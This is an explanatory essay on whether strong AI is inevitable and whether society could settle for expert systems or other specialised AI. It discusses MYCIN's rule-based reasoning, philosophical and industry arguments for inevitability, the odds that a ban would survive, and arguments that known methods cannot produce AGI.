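# Whether strong AI is inevitable, and whether society could stop at expert systems and other specialised AI

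## What strong AI, expert systems and specialised systems are

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, such as diagnosing illness, drafting contracts, writing software and doing research. Several companies are trying to build it, mostly under the newer name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people think it is inevitable. Others think a society could decline to build it and get most of what it wants from specialised AI, with each system built for one field. Expert systems were an early success of specialised AI. These programs of the 1970s and 1980s applied a specialist's rules to problems in a single field. People who favour specialised AI over strong AI still often describe the future they want as one of increasingly complex expert systems.

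### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" comes from philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of computer models of human thought. On the "weak" view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. On the "strong" view, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them.

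Searle accepted weak AI but argued against strong AI. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader is not told whether he ate it, but knows that he did not. Schank's program could print the right answer by using a stored description of what happens in restaurants. Believers in strong AI held that the machine had understood the story.

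To test that, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. When people outside hand him symbols, he uses the rulebook to work out which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, they regard one batch as a story, another as questions and his output as answers. With practice and a good enough rulebook, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

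The most common reply was that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply can say that a second system, which does understand Chinese, now exists inside him. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that the man gives the right answers.

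In his Chinese room argument, Searle concedes much that bears on whether strong AI is inevitable. He grants that the room gives perfect answers. If he is right, a machine could do every piece of cognitive work as well as a person without understanding any of it, and it would disrupt the labour market just as much. He also thought artificial minds were possible, since he took the brain to be a machine and held that another machine with the same causal powers could think.

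Outside philosophy, people came to use the phrase without the claim about minds. Engineers and forecasters mostly care about what a system can accomplish, which they can try to measure. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, treat "strong AI", "general AI", "human-level AI" and AGI as labels within one long-running ambition to build machines whose intelligence rivals that of people. They also say that anyone defining the goal has to choose between requiring human-like processes and requiring only results. *Levels of AGI*, an influential proposal from Google DeepMind, requires only results because they are easier to test, and so leaves consciousness out. From here on, "strong AI" means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, whether or not it understands or feels anything. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across the same range.

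Even the later sense leaves room for different definitions. OpenAI's charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so pay determines which work counts. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would track the fraction of human jobs machines could do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar American home to make a cup of coffee. His test would require a body, while *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that none of these choices is purely technical, because each rests on a view about which human abilities matter. They are right, and as a result two people can agree on everything a machine does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

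### How an expert system reasons

The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines an expert system as an AI program that provides expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that can easily take in new knowledge. It traces the idea to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program for working out the structure of organic molecules, and describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

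An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the program's knowledge of its field, in MYCIN's case mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine applies the rules to the case at hand. Knowledge engineers fill the knowledge base by questioning specialists and turning their answers into rules. Because the two parts are separate, an engineer can add or correct a rule about bacteria without changing the inference engine.

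Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is a bacteroides, a kind of bacterium common in the gut. The number is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

An inference engine can run such rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, and adds the conclusions to those facts. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism. The engine collects all the rules that bear on that goal and checks their conditions one by one. If a condition depends on something unknown, such as whether the organism needs oxygen, finding that out becomes a new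 goal with its own rules. When the rules run out, the program prompts the doctor for the answer, and if the doctor doesn't know, it drops the rule that needed it. Van Melle reproduces a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. After dozens of questions, the program lists four likely organisms, recommends one drug that covers all four, and calculates the dose from the patient's weight.

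Medical evidence rarely settles anything alone, so MYCIN needed a way to add up hints. Take van Melle's rule, which supports bacteroides with a certainty of 0.6, and suppose that a second rule (an invented one) supports the same diagnosis with 0.4 because the infection probably entered through the gut. Simple addition would give 1.0, complete certainty, from two pieces of evidence that are each far from conclusive. For two positive factors X and Y, the formula in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account by MYCIN's builders, is instead

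X + Y × (1 − X).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76. The first rule leaves belief 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes four-tenths of that gap. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76, and the total cannot exceed 1 however many uncertain rules are combined.

Doubt about the facts also lowers the certainty of the conclusion. *Stanford CF Algebra*, a page of course notes by Lacher, explains the calculation. When a rule has several conditions that must all hold, the program takes the certainty of the least certain one and multiplies it by the certainty of the rule. If the laboratory is only 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen, van Melle's rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 instead of 0.6, and the combined figure falls from 0.76 to about 0.69.

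Most of MYCIN's certainty factors came from the judgement of specialists, and many of them combined how likely something was with how much it mattered, so 0.76 does not mean a 76 per cent chance that the patient has a bacteroides infection. For example, a rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists most common antibiotics and often kills, so that the program would not miss it. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas that MYCIN used to combine them.

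MYCIN's builders knew about several weaknesses and fixed those that caused trouble. In the early version, eight or nine rules in favour of a diagnosis could bring the belief to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, and MYCIN disregarded findings below 0.2. Van Melle rewrote the formula for conflicting evidence, which raised the result in the same case to about 0.99. Another weakness remained, which was that many weak pieces of evidence add up to near-certainty under the formula. Ten rules of strength 0.2 yield 0.89, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this never became serious in infectious disease but that other fields might need a different formula. So even the part of the system that looked general worked partly because of the field it was used in.

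The method let doctors inspect the program's reasoning. During one consultation, MYCIN printed a question about whether the laboratory had added a certain enzyme to a blood culture. The doctor could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply, which used the answer to judge whether the organism was a contaminant. Typing WHY again displayed the rule behind that one, and HOW displayed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. A specialist who disagreed could point to the faulty rule and have it changed. However, somebody had to write every rule. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes 200 rules in 1975, and an editor's note puts the number at almost 500 by 1978. They covered infections and the drugs for treating them, so MYCIN could not help with a broken wrist.

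### Systems that learn, for one field or for many

A specialised system need not contain any hand-written rules. To build one that identifies bacteria, a hospital might gather the records of a hundred thousand past infections in which the laboratory eventually named the organism. Engineers would feed these to a program with many adjustable numerical weights. Its first guesses would be useless, but after each guess a training procedure would adjust the weights to reduce the error slightly. After enough rounds, the program may predict well for patients whose records were not used in training. Nobody has written a rule saying that rod-shaped organisms matter. If they do, some trace of that fact is spread across thousands of weights that no doctor can read.

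This program and MYCIN serve the same purpose, and neither can help with a broken wrist, but their knowledge comes from different sources. MYCIN could contain only what a specialist managed to put into words, whereas a learning system can pick up patterns that no specialist has noticed. It can also pick up quirks of the records that no specialist would want it to learn. With enough data, it can improve without further interviews, but it loses the readable chain of rules.

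A general-purpose model also learns from data, but the data range over almost everything people write down. Developers train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code, and then train it further to follow instructions. Predicting medical or legal text requires some knowledge of medicine or law. A user can therefore apply the same model to a diagnosis, a contract or a program without anyone rebuilding it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a current example. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's best model for operating a computer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which it laid out circuit boards, turned digital models into game-like environments and built web applications.

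A general-purpose model is not necessarily strong, because it can attempt nearly everything and do much of it badly. Breadth and level of performance therefore need separate measurement. Autonomy is also distinct from breadth. Tool AI answers or computes on request and leaves the decisions and actions to people, as MYCIN did when it recommended a drug and a doctor wrote the prescription. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself. A narrow system can be an agent, such as a program that trades shares all day, and people can use a very broad model purely as a tool. Proposals to stop short of strong AI sometimes aim to limit breadth and sometimes autonomy, and a rule against one would not automatically restrict the other.

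Taken literally, getting by with ever more complex expert systems means writing more programs like MYCIN, with more rules. Its prospects depend on whether specialists can state what they know and whether engineers can keep huge collections of rules in order. People who propose this today often mean specialised AI of any kind, including systems that learn. Then the difficulty of writing rules hardly matters, and the doubts are whether a collection of narrow systems can do the work people want from a general one, and whether each will stay narrow as its makers improve it. A person could consistently think the literal version is hopeless and the looser one is workable.

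### What "inevitable" can mean

"Strong AI is inevitable" can mean at least three things. The mildest claim is that strong AI is possible, meaning that nothing in physics or the nature of intelligence rules it out and people could in principle find a way to build it. A bolder claim is that strong AI will be built if nobody prevents it, because the money, talent and curiosity now directed at it are enough to produce it. The boldest is that nobody can prevent it.

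Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. The human brain is good evidence that matter can be arranged to do all human cognitive work, but it doesn't show whether present methods are leading to an artificial equivalent. A steep rise in what AI systems can do supports the claim that strong AI will come by default, but has little bearing on whether governments could halt the work. Showing that nobody can prevent strong AI requires facts about people and institutions: what rivals would do if one of them stopped, how visible the work is from outside, and how long an agreement would hold.

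"Nobody can prevent it" also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker is that no single company or country can prevent strong AI, since another would carry on. The stronger is that all of them together could not prevent it, even if they wanted to. The weaker reading is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with an agreement that works. People who argue that competition between companies makes strong AI inevitable have usually shown, at best, that it is futile for one company to stop alone.

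The claim that strong AI is inevitable also needs a time limit. If a ban held for thirty years, someone who believed in inevitability could always reply that strong AI would still come later. But thirty years is long enough to change what a society does with the technology when it comes, so the claim would have lost most of its practical interest. The version worth arguing about is that no feasible effort could delay strong AI for long enough to matter.

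If strong AI already exists, then it is possible and nobody prevented it, which settles part of the question. In late 2026, people with good access to the evidence disagree about whether it exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there" when he discussed GPT-6 Astra in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, as quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn their way around unfamiliar puzzle environments, declined to draw that conclusion. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Yet the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, wrote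 that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which does not rule out that it is AGI. The two sides largely agree on what the model did but have no shared standard for what would be enough. AGI Society notes that Brockman named no definition or test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. By the demanding standard of nearly all cognitive work, the claim that strong AI has arrived remains unproven, because researchers have yet to try GPT-6 Astra on several of the abilities that proposed tests of general intelligence require.

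## The case that strong AI will be built whatever anyone decides

If strong AI does not exist yet, it may still be on its way whatever anyone wants. Writers on technology argued this decades before large language models, and the heads of leading AI companies have argued it since. Combining the points that defenders stress gives an argument with five premises:

1. Strong AI is physically possible, since human brains are physical things and already do all human cognitive work.
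2. It promises very large economic and military rewards to whoever builds it.
3. Many companies and countries can try to build it independently.
4. Each step toward it is useful in itself, so builders never reach a natural stopping point.
5. No authority can make all of them stop.

The conclusion is that somebody will build strong AI whatever anyone else decides.

Only the claim about authority rules out prevention, so the word "inevitable" rests on that claim.

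The lack of a stopping point is perhaps the least obvious part of the case. A programme to land people on the Moon returns little until somebody lands, so a government that loses patience can cancel it, but AI makes money while it is still being developed. A firm that sells software for checking contracts might improve it to handle longer documents, then to look up case law, then to draft replies to the other side. Customers would pay for every improvement, and nobody at the firm would need to have strong AI in mind. Yet strong AI also needs to follow long arguments, find relevant facts and write persuasive answers. A society that wanted to stop short of strong AI would at some point have to turn down a useful product much like the one it had just accepted.

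### A ban that hands the lead to someone else

The classic statement of this case is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

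Vinge took seriously the possibility that strong AI would never come. Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot think, or the hardware might fall short. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

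Vernor Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, so passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This reason supports a weaker conclusion than the one Vinge drew from it. If one country bans a technology, another can take the lead. But if all governments passed the same ban out of fear, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that hid from all of them. Whether either could build strong AI depends on how much equipment it would need and how easily outsiders could notice that equipment. Vinge does not discuss these questions in his passage on bans.

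Vinge's stronger argument for the conclusion was based on what he called intelligence amplification, meaning networks, interfaces and software that make people with computers more capable than people without them. He thought this might well be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He observed that most people doing this work did not recognise it as intelligence amplification. A ban on AI laboratories would miss them, and a ban broad enough to include them would cover much of ordinary computing. However, intelligence amplification could produce superhuman intelligence without producing strong AI, because it would still need people, while strong AI could do the work alone.

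The argument reached a wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* and called for "relinquishment", or deliberately abandoning research on the most dangerous new technologies. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he described giving up technological advance as "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he wrote that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped", and that "This is a race, and there is no alternative."

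"Economic suicide" fairly describes what could happen to a country that gave up a major technology alone while its rivals carried on. If they all gave it up, they would lose the growth it might have brought, but none would fall behind the others. Kurzweil was also defending technological advance in general, and a society that declined only strong AI while still improving specialised systems for medicine or engineering would give up much less. A large part of the dispute over specialised AI is about how much less, and anyone who calls that choice "suicide" is assuming that the loss would still be ruinous.

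### Forecasts with a condition attached

Two philosophers have stated the case more carefully than Vinge or Kurzweil, and both attached a condition to it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to restate talk of runaway machine intelligence as an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, in each case "absent defeaters". The first claim is the one that concerns strong AI.

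Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting strong AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Someone could reject both arguments by holding, for instance, that the mind involves a non-physical process that no machine could copy, and Chalmers did not consider that question entirely settled. But Searle's Chinese room is not an objection to either argument, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour.

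He used "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 above one half. He thought that software was the bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that the field's long record of failed predictions should make optimists careful.

Chalmers argued that AI will come "absent defeaters". In the published paper, he defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. If people turned out to be incapable of writing the software, that would show the argument was wrong and would not count as a defeater. Some listeners took the phrase as a broader escape clause. A 2009 post on Rationally Speaking, the blog of the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, discussed an earlier talk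 by Chalmers and glossed the phrase as "absent anything that may get in the way". Chalmers pointed out in the paper that a broader definition would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

Chalmers gave disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples of defeaters, the things that could keep AI from being built. A nuclear war might set technology back a long way. People might lose interest in building AI, or decide that it would be bad and prevent the research. He called defeaters motivational when people could build AI but do not want to enough, and situational when they want to but circumstances such as a war stop them. A ban could work in either way, because researchers who accepted its reasons would lack the motive, and those who rejected them might still lack the money or the machines.

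Chalmers's argument assumes that people who are able to do something, want to enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Once he has argued that people will be able to build AI, "there will be AI, absent defeaters" follows almost by definition, so his claim that AI will be built is close to a claim that it can be. He acknowledged that facts internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude a decision to prevent it, though people might argue on other grounds about how likely such a decision is. Prinz (2013), replying to him, concluded that superintelligence on this argument is "likely, but not quite inevitable", and that how likely depends on how likely the defeaters are.

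Nick Bostrom's version of the argument covers all technology. In *The Future of Humanity* and other works, he proposed the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The conjecture gives no dates, and it applies to capabilities regardless of which design achieves them first. It therefore covers strong AI if strong AI is physically possible.

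How much Bostrom's conjecture implies about a ban depends on which efforts have to continue. If the condition means work on the technology in question, a society that stops work on strong AI has not met it, and the conjecture implies nothing about what happens next. If it means science and technology as a whole, a ban on one line of research leaves the condition satisfied, and strong AI should still arrive eventually by some other route. The second reading supports inevitability much better, but it assumes that no society can hold back one technology for good while developing the rest, which supporters of a ban deny. Bostrom offered this as a conjecture, and it would be a mistake to use it as evidence on that point.

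### What simultaneous inventions show

Inventors often reach the same result independently, which suggests that inventions depend less on particular people than on what their society already knows. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, mostly from histories of science. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other, and at least six men claimed to have put electric motors on a railway. Kelly (2010), a later defender of inevitability, quotes their comment on that case: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

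The same argument is easy to make about AI. Given fast computers, huge collections of text and a procedure for adjusting numerical weights, the large language model seems inevitable.

A list of coincidences cannot answer that, because it does not show how often they happen. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that Ogburn and Thomas did not count the ideas that only one person had. Studies that try to count them find low rates of independent discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy doubles this to roughly 2.5 per cent for a whole project, assuming that the average project was half finished. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their finished models in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have done the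 same work. That happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins.

Clancy uses such rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. An ordinary idea may therefore well go unpublished for decades.

Ideas are different when people can see in advance that they are important. The group of proteins that attracted the most work received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance that someone takes up an idea rises to 10 per cent, the chance that it lies untouched for twenty years drops to 12 per cent. Strong AI is clearly one of these important ideas, because everybody in the field can see its value. The defenders of inevitability are right that if one company had never existed, another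 would probably have found much the same methods before long.

However, this shows only that individual inventors are replaceable. Bell was replaceable, but that does not show that society as a whole could not have chosen to do without the telephone, since nobody was trying to. Ogburn and Thomas could list only inventions that people had made, so a technology that every society had considered and rejected would not appear on their list, however many inventors could have produced it.

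The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A government can do little about accumulated knowledge, but it can strongly influence attention, because it pays for research and can make some kinds illegal. Clancy's account of the Cold War illustrates how much attention matters. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians, who had little contact with Americans, had done a great deal of work on similar problems. The Americans had the talent to do the same work, but too few of them were studying those problems.

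Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on his website, that the historical case is limited, because a convincing proof would require rerunning history with disturbances and getting the same inventions each time.

### How builders have used the argument

People who build AI have used its supposed inevitability as a reason to take part. In May 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

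To get from the premise that AI is coming to his conclusion, Altman would also have to believe that a better builder is worth an earlier arrival. Even if AI is certain to arrive, the date is not, and a new competitor can bring it forward and leave everyone less time for precautions. The reasoning is also somewhat circular when many people follow it, because each person who builds AI on the grounds that others will build it anyway gives those others another reason to continue.

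In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the argument at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He is writing about systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, which is well beyond strong AI. He says the recipe for building them is so simple that they almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. In his view, their creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people first learned to control fire.

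The remark about the transistor adds little support to the argument. If the recipe is as simple as Amodei says, many groups will be able to follow it, which makes a ban harder to maintain but not necessarily impossible. And if strong AI was inevitable once people had fire, the same reasoning applies to every technology since, including any that people have given up. It therefore can't explain why strong AI in particular would survive a ban.

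Amodei's main argument is that if one company stopped, its rivals would build the same systems nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he argues that authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal. Unlike Vinge, he explains why an agreement among several governments might still fail, and he names the governments he expects to stay outside it.

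He then makes a proposal that is in tension with the rest of his argument. He says democracies can slow the autocracies down for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make chips. Democracies can use that time to build more carefully, while a common legal framework manages the race between their own companies. If that is right, even the simple recipe for AI needs chips that some governments can withhold from others, and those governments can also regulate the companies on their own territory. They would then have much more power over AI than the word "untenable" implies, though not enough to stop it worldwide, because the controls would gain them only a few years and they would have to restrain themselves as well.

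Amodei says governments use so little of it because of money. AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, and he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures. He calls this "the trap". In Chalmers's terms, he is describing a missing motive as much as a missing ability, and motives can change. Amodei's own emphasis had shifted by September 2026, when he called for the industry to slow down. Elsewhere in the January essay he calls the conviction that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can stop AI may also be partly self-fulfilling, since a government that thinks a treaty is hopeless has no reason to negotiate one.

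People who profit from building strong AI have an interest in arguing that it is inevitable, because they bear less of the blame for its dangers if it is coming anyway. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false. Vinge, who had no company to defend, reached the same conclusion in 1993.

### Whether a delay counts as a prevention

A defender of inevitability can accept most of these objections and still reply that they show only how people might delay strong AI. A single success in any year would defeat a ban. Computers would keep getting cheaper for other reasons, and the published methods would still be in libraries. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and Bostrom set no date, so a treaty that collapsed after forty years would not count against either view.

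If a worldwide ban has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given year, the chance that it survives for n years is 0.98 to the power n. That is 67 per cent after twenty years, 36 per cent after fifty and 13 per cent after a hundred. A smaller yearly risk would make the ban likely to last longer, but as long as that risk never falls below some fixed amount above zero, the ban will almost certainly fail eventually.

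The argument depends on that last condition. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, as inspectors gain experience and researchers move to other work. The chance that the ban survives then never falls below about 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the risk might well rise instead, because cheaper chips and better methods would put strong AI within reach of smaller groups, which are harder to watch. Time alone therefore does not guarantee that strong AI will eventually be built. That depends on whether the means of enforcing a ban improve faster than the means of evading one, and the existence of brains and the history of the telephone do not help to settle that question.

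Defenders of inevitability also value delay more than their reply implies. Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he added that people would still initiate it and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Amodei wants chip controls because a few extra years would let democracies pay more attention to the risks. If a few years are worth that much effort, a delay of several decades would be worth far more, even if strong AI were still built afterwards.

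## The case that strong AI cannot be built by known methods

Laws against strong AI matter only if people could otherwise build it. Several researchers doubt that, some much more strongly than others. The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe hold that no computer will ever match human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that a computer could in principle, but claim to have proved that training a program on data cannot feasibly achieve this. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of large language models, think only that the approach most companies are taking will not produce strong AI.

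### A brain too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. Rapaport (2023) breaks their argument into steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. They argue that no model can do this well enough, because the brain is a complex system and complex systems cannot be predicted that well mathematically.

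Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a stricter sense than "complicated". Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas in a tank by averaging over its molecules, but averaging over a complex system loses information that matters. Its next step also depends on more than the last one or two. In a conversation, for example, a joke may depend on a remark someone made an hour earlier. Landgrebe and Smith regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest complex systems, and say that no model can compute even turbulent flows.

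If they are right, they have answered Chalmers's argument from simulating a brain but not his argument from evolution. Evolution produced intelligence without a model of anything, which counts against the premise that modelling is the only way to produce it.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, replies that Landgrebe and Smith conflate two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. Their argument depends on the second meaning, which is the one they say they intend. They cite, as an example of mathematical impossibility, the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof of their own. Instead they argue that each existing kind of model falls short. They add that the missing advance would have to go further than the calculus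 of Newton and Leibniz, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

Rapaport argues that even a proof would not rule out strong AI, because strong AI doesn't require a perfect model. A program can produce the same outputs as a person without copying the steps in the person's head. People also vary widely in ability, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers don't have that kind of reliability, and Rapaport thinks what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

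Machine learning is already useful despite being imperfect. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learned models cope with complex systems by using probability. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is useful even though the forecaster has not worked out the movement of every parcel of air.

Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data for training a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond that way, although he denied that it understood anything. If strong AI is defined by results, only the responses matter. The argument from complexity gives good reason to expect that machines will make mistakes, but this is a much weaker conclusion than Landgrebe and Smith wanted.

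### A proof about learning from data

Landgrebe and Smith offer no mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) do in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could reproduce it. But they dispute the inference that what is possible in principle is feasible in practice, and above all the claim that AGI is inevitable and close.

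Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as needed from a distribution D, which sets how likely each pair is to appear. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the program stays below some maximum size.

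The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the human-like ones in situation s. A program that chose at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr Ingenia's program A has only to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like. Random choice then succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program passes if it succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time. The method may even fail on most attempts, so long as its chance of producing such a program is not negligible.

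The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps finishes after 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about forty thousand years on a computer that runs a billion billion steps a second.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction, starting from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each pairing a string of bits with one further bit. The solver knows that either some short, efficient program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's samples several times and test the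 resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, there almost certainly would be no perfect program. The puzzle would then be tractable, contradicting Hirahara's proof, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only when people test it carelessly. They apply the same reasoning to minds assembled from parts. If engineers could tractably model each human capacity and tractably join the models, they could tractably model the whole, which the theorem excludes. The result would therefore also apply to a network of specialised systems.

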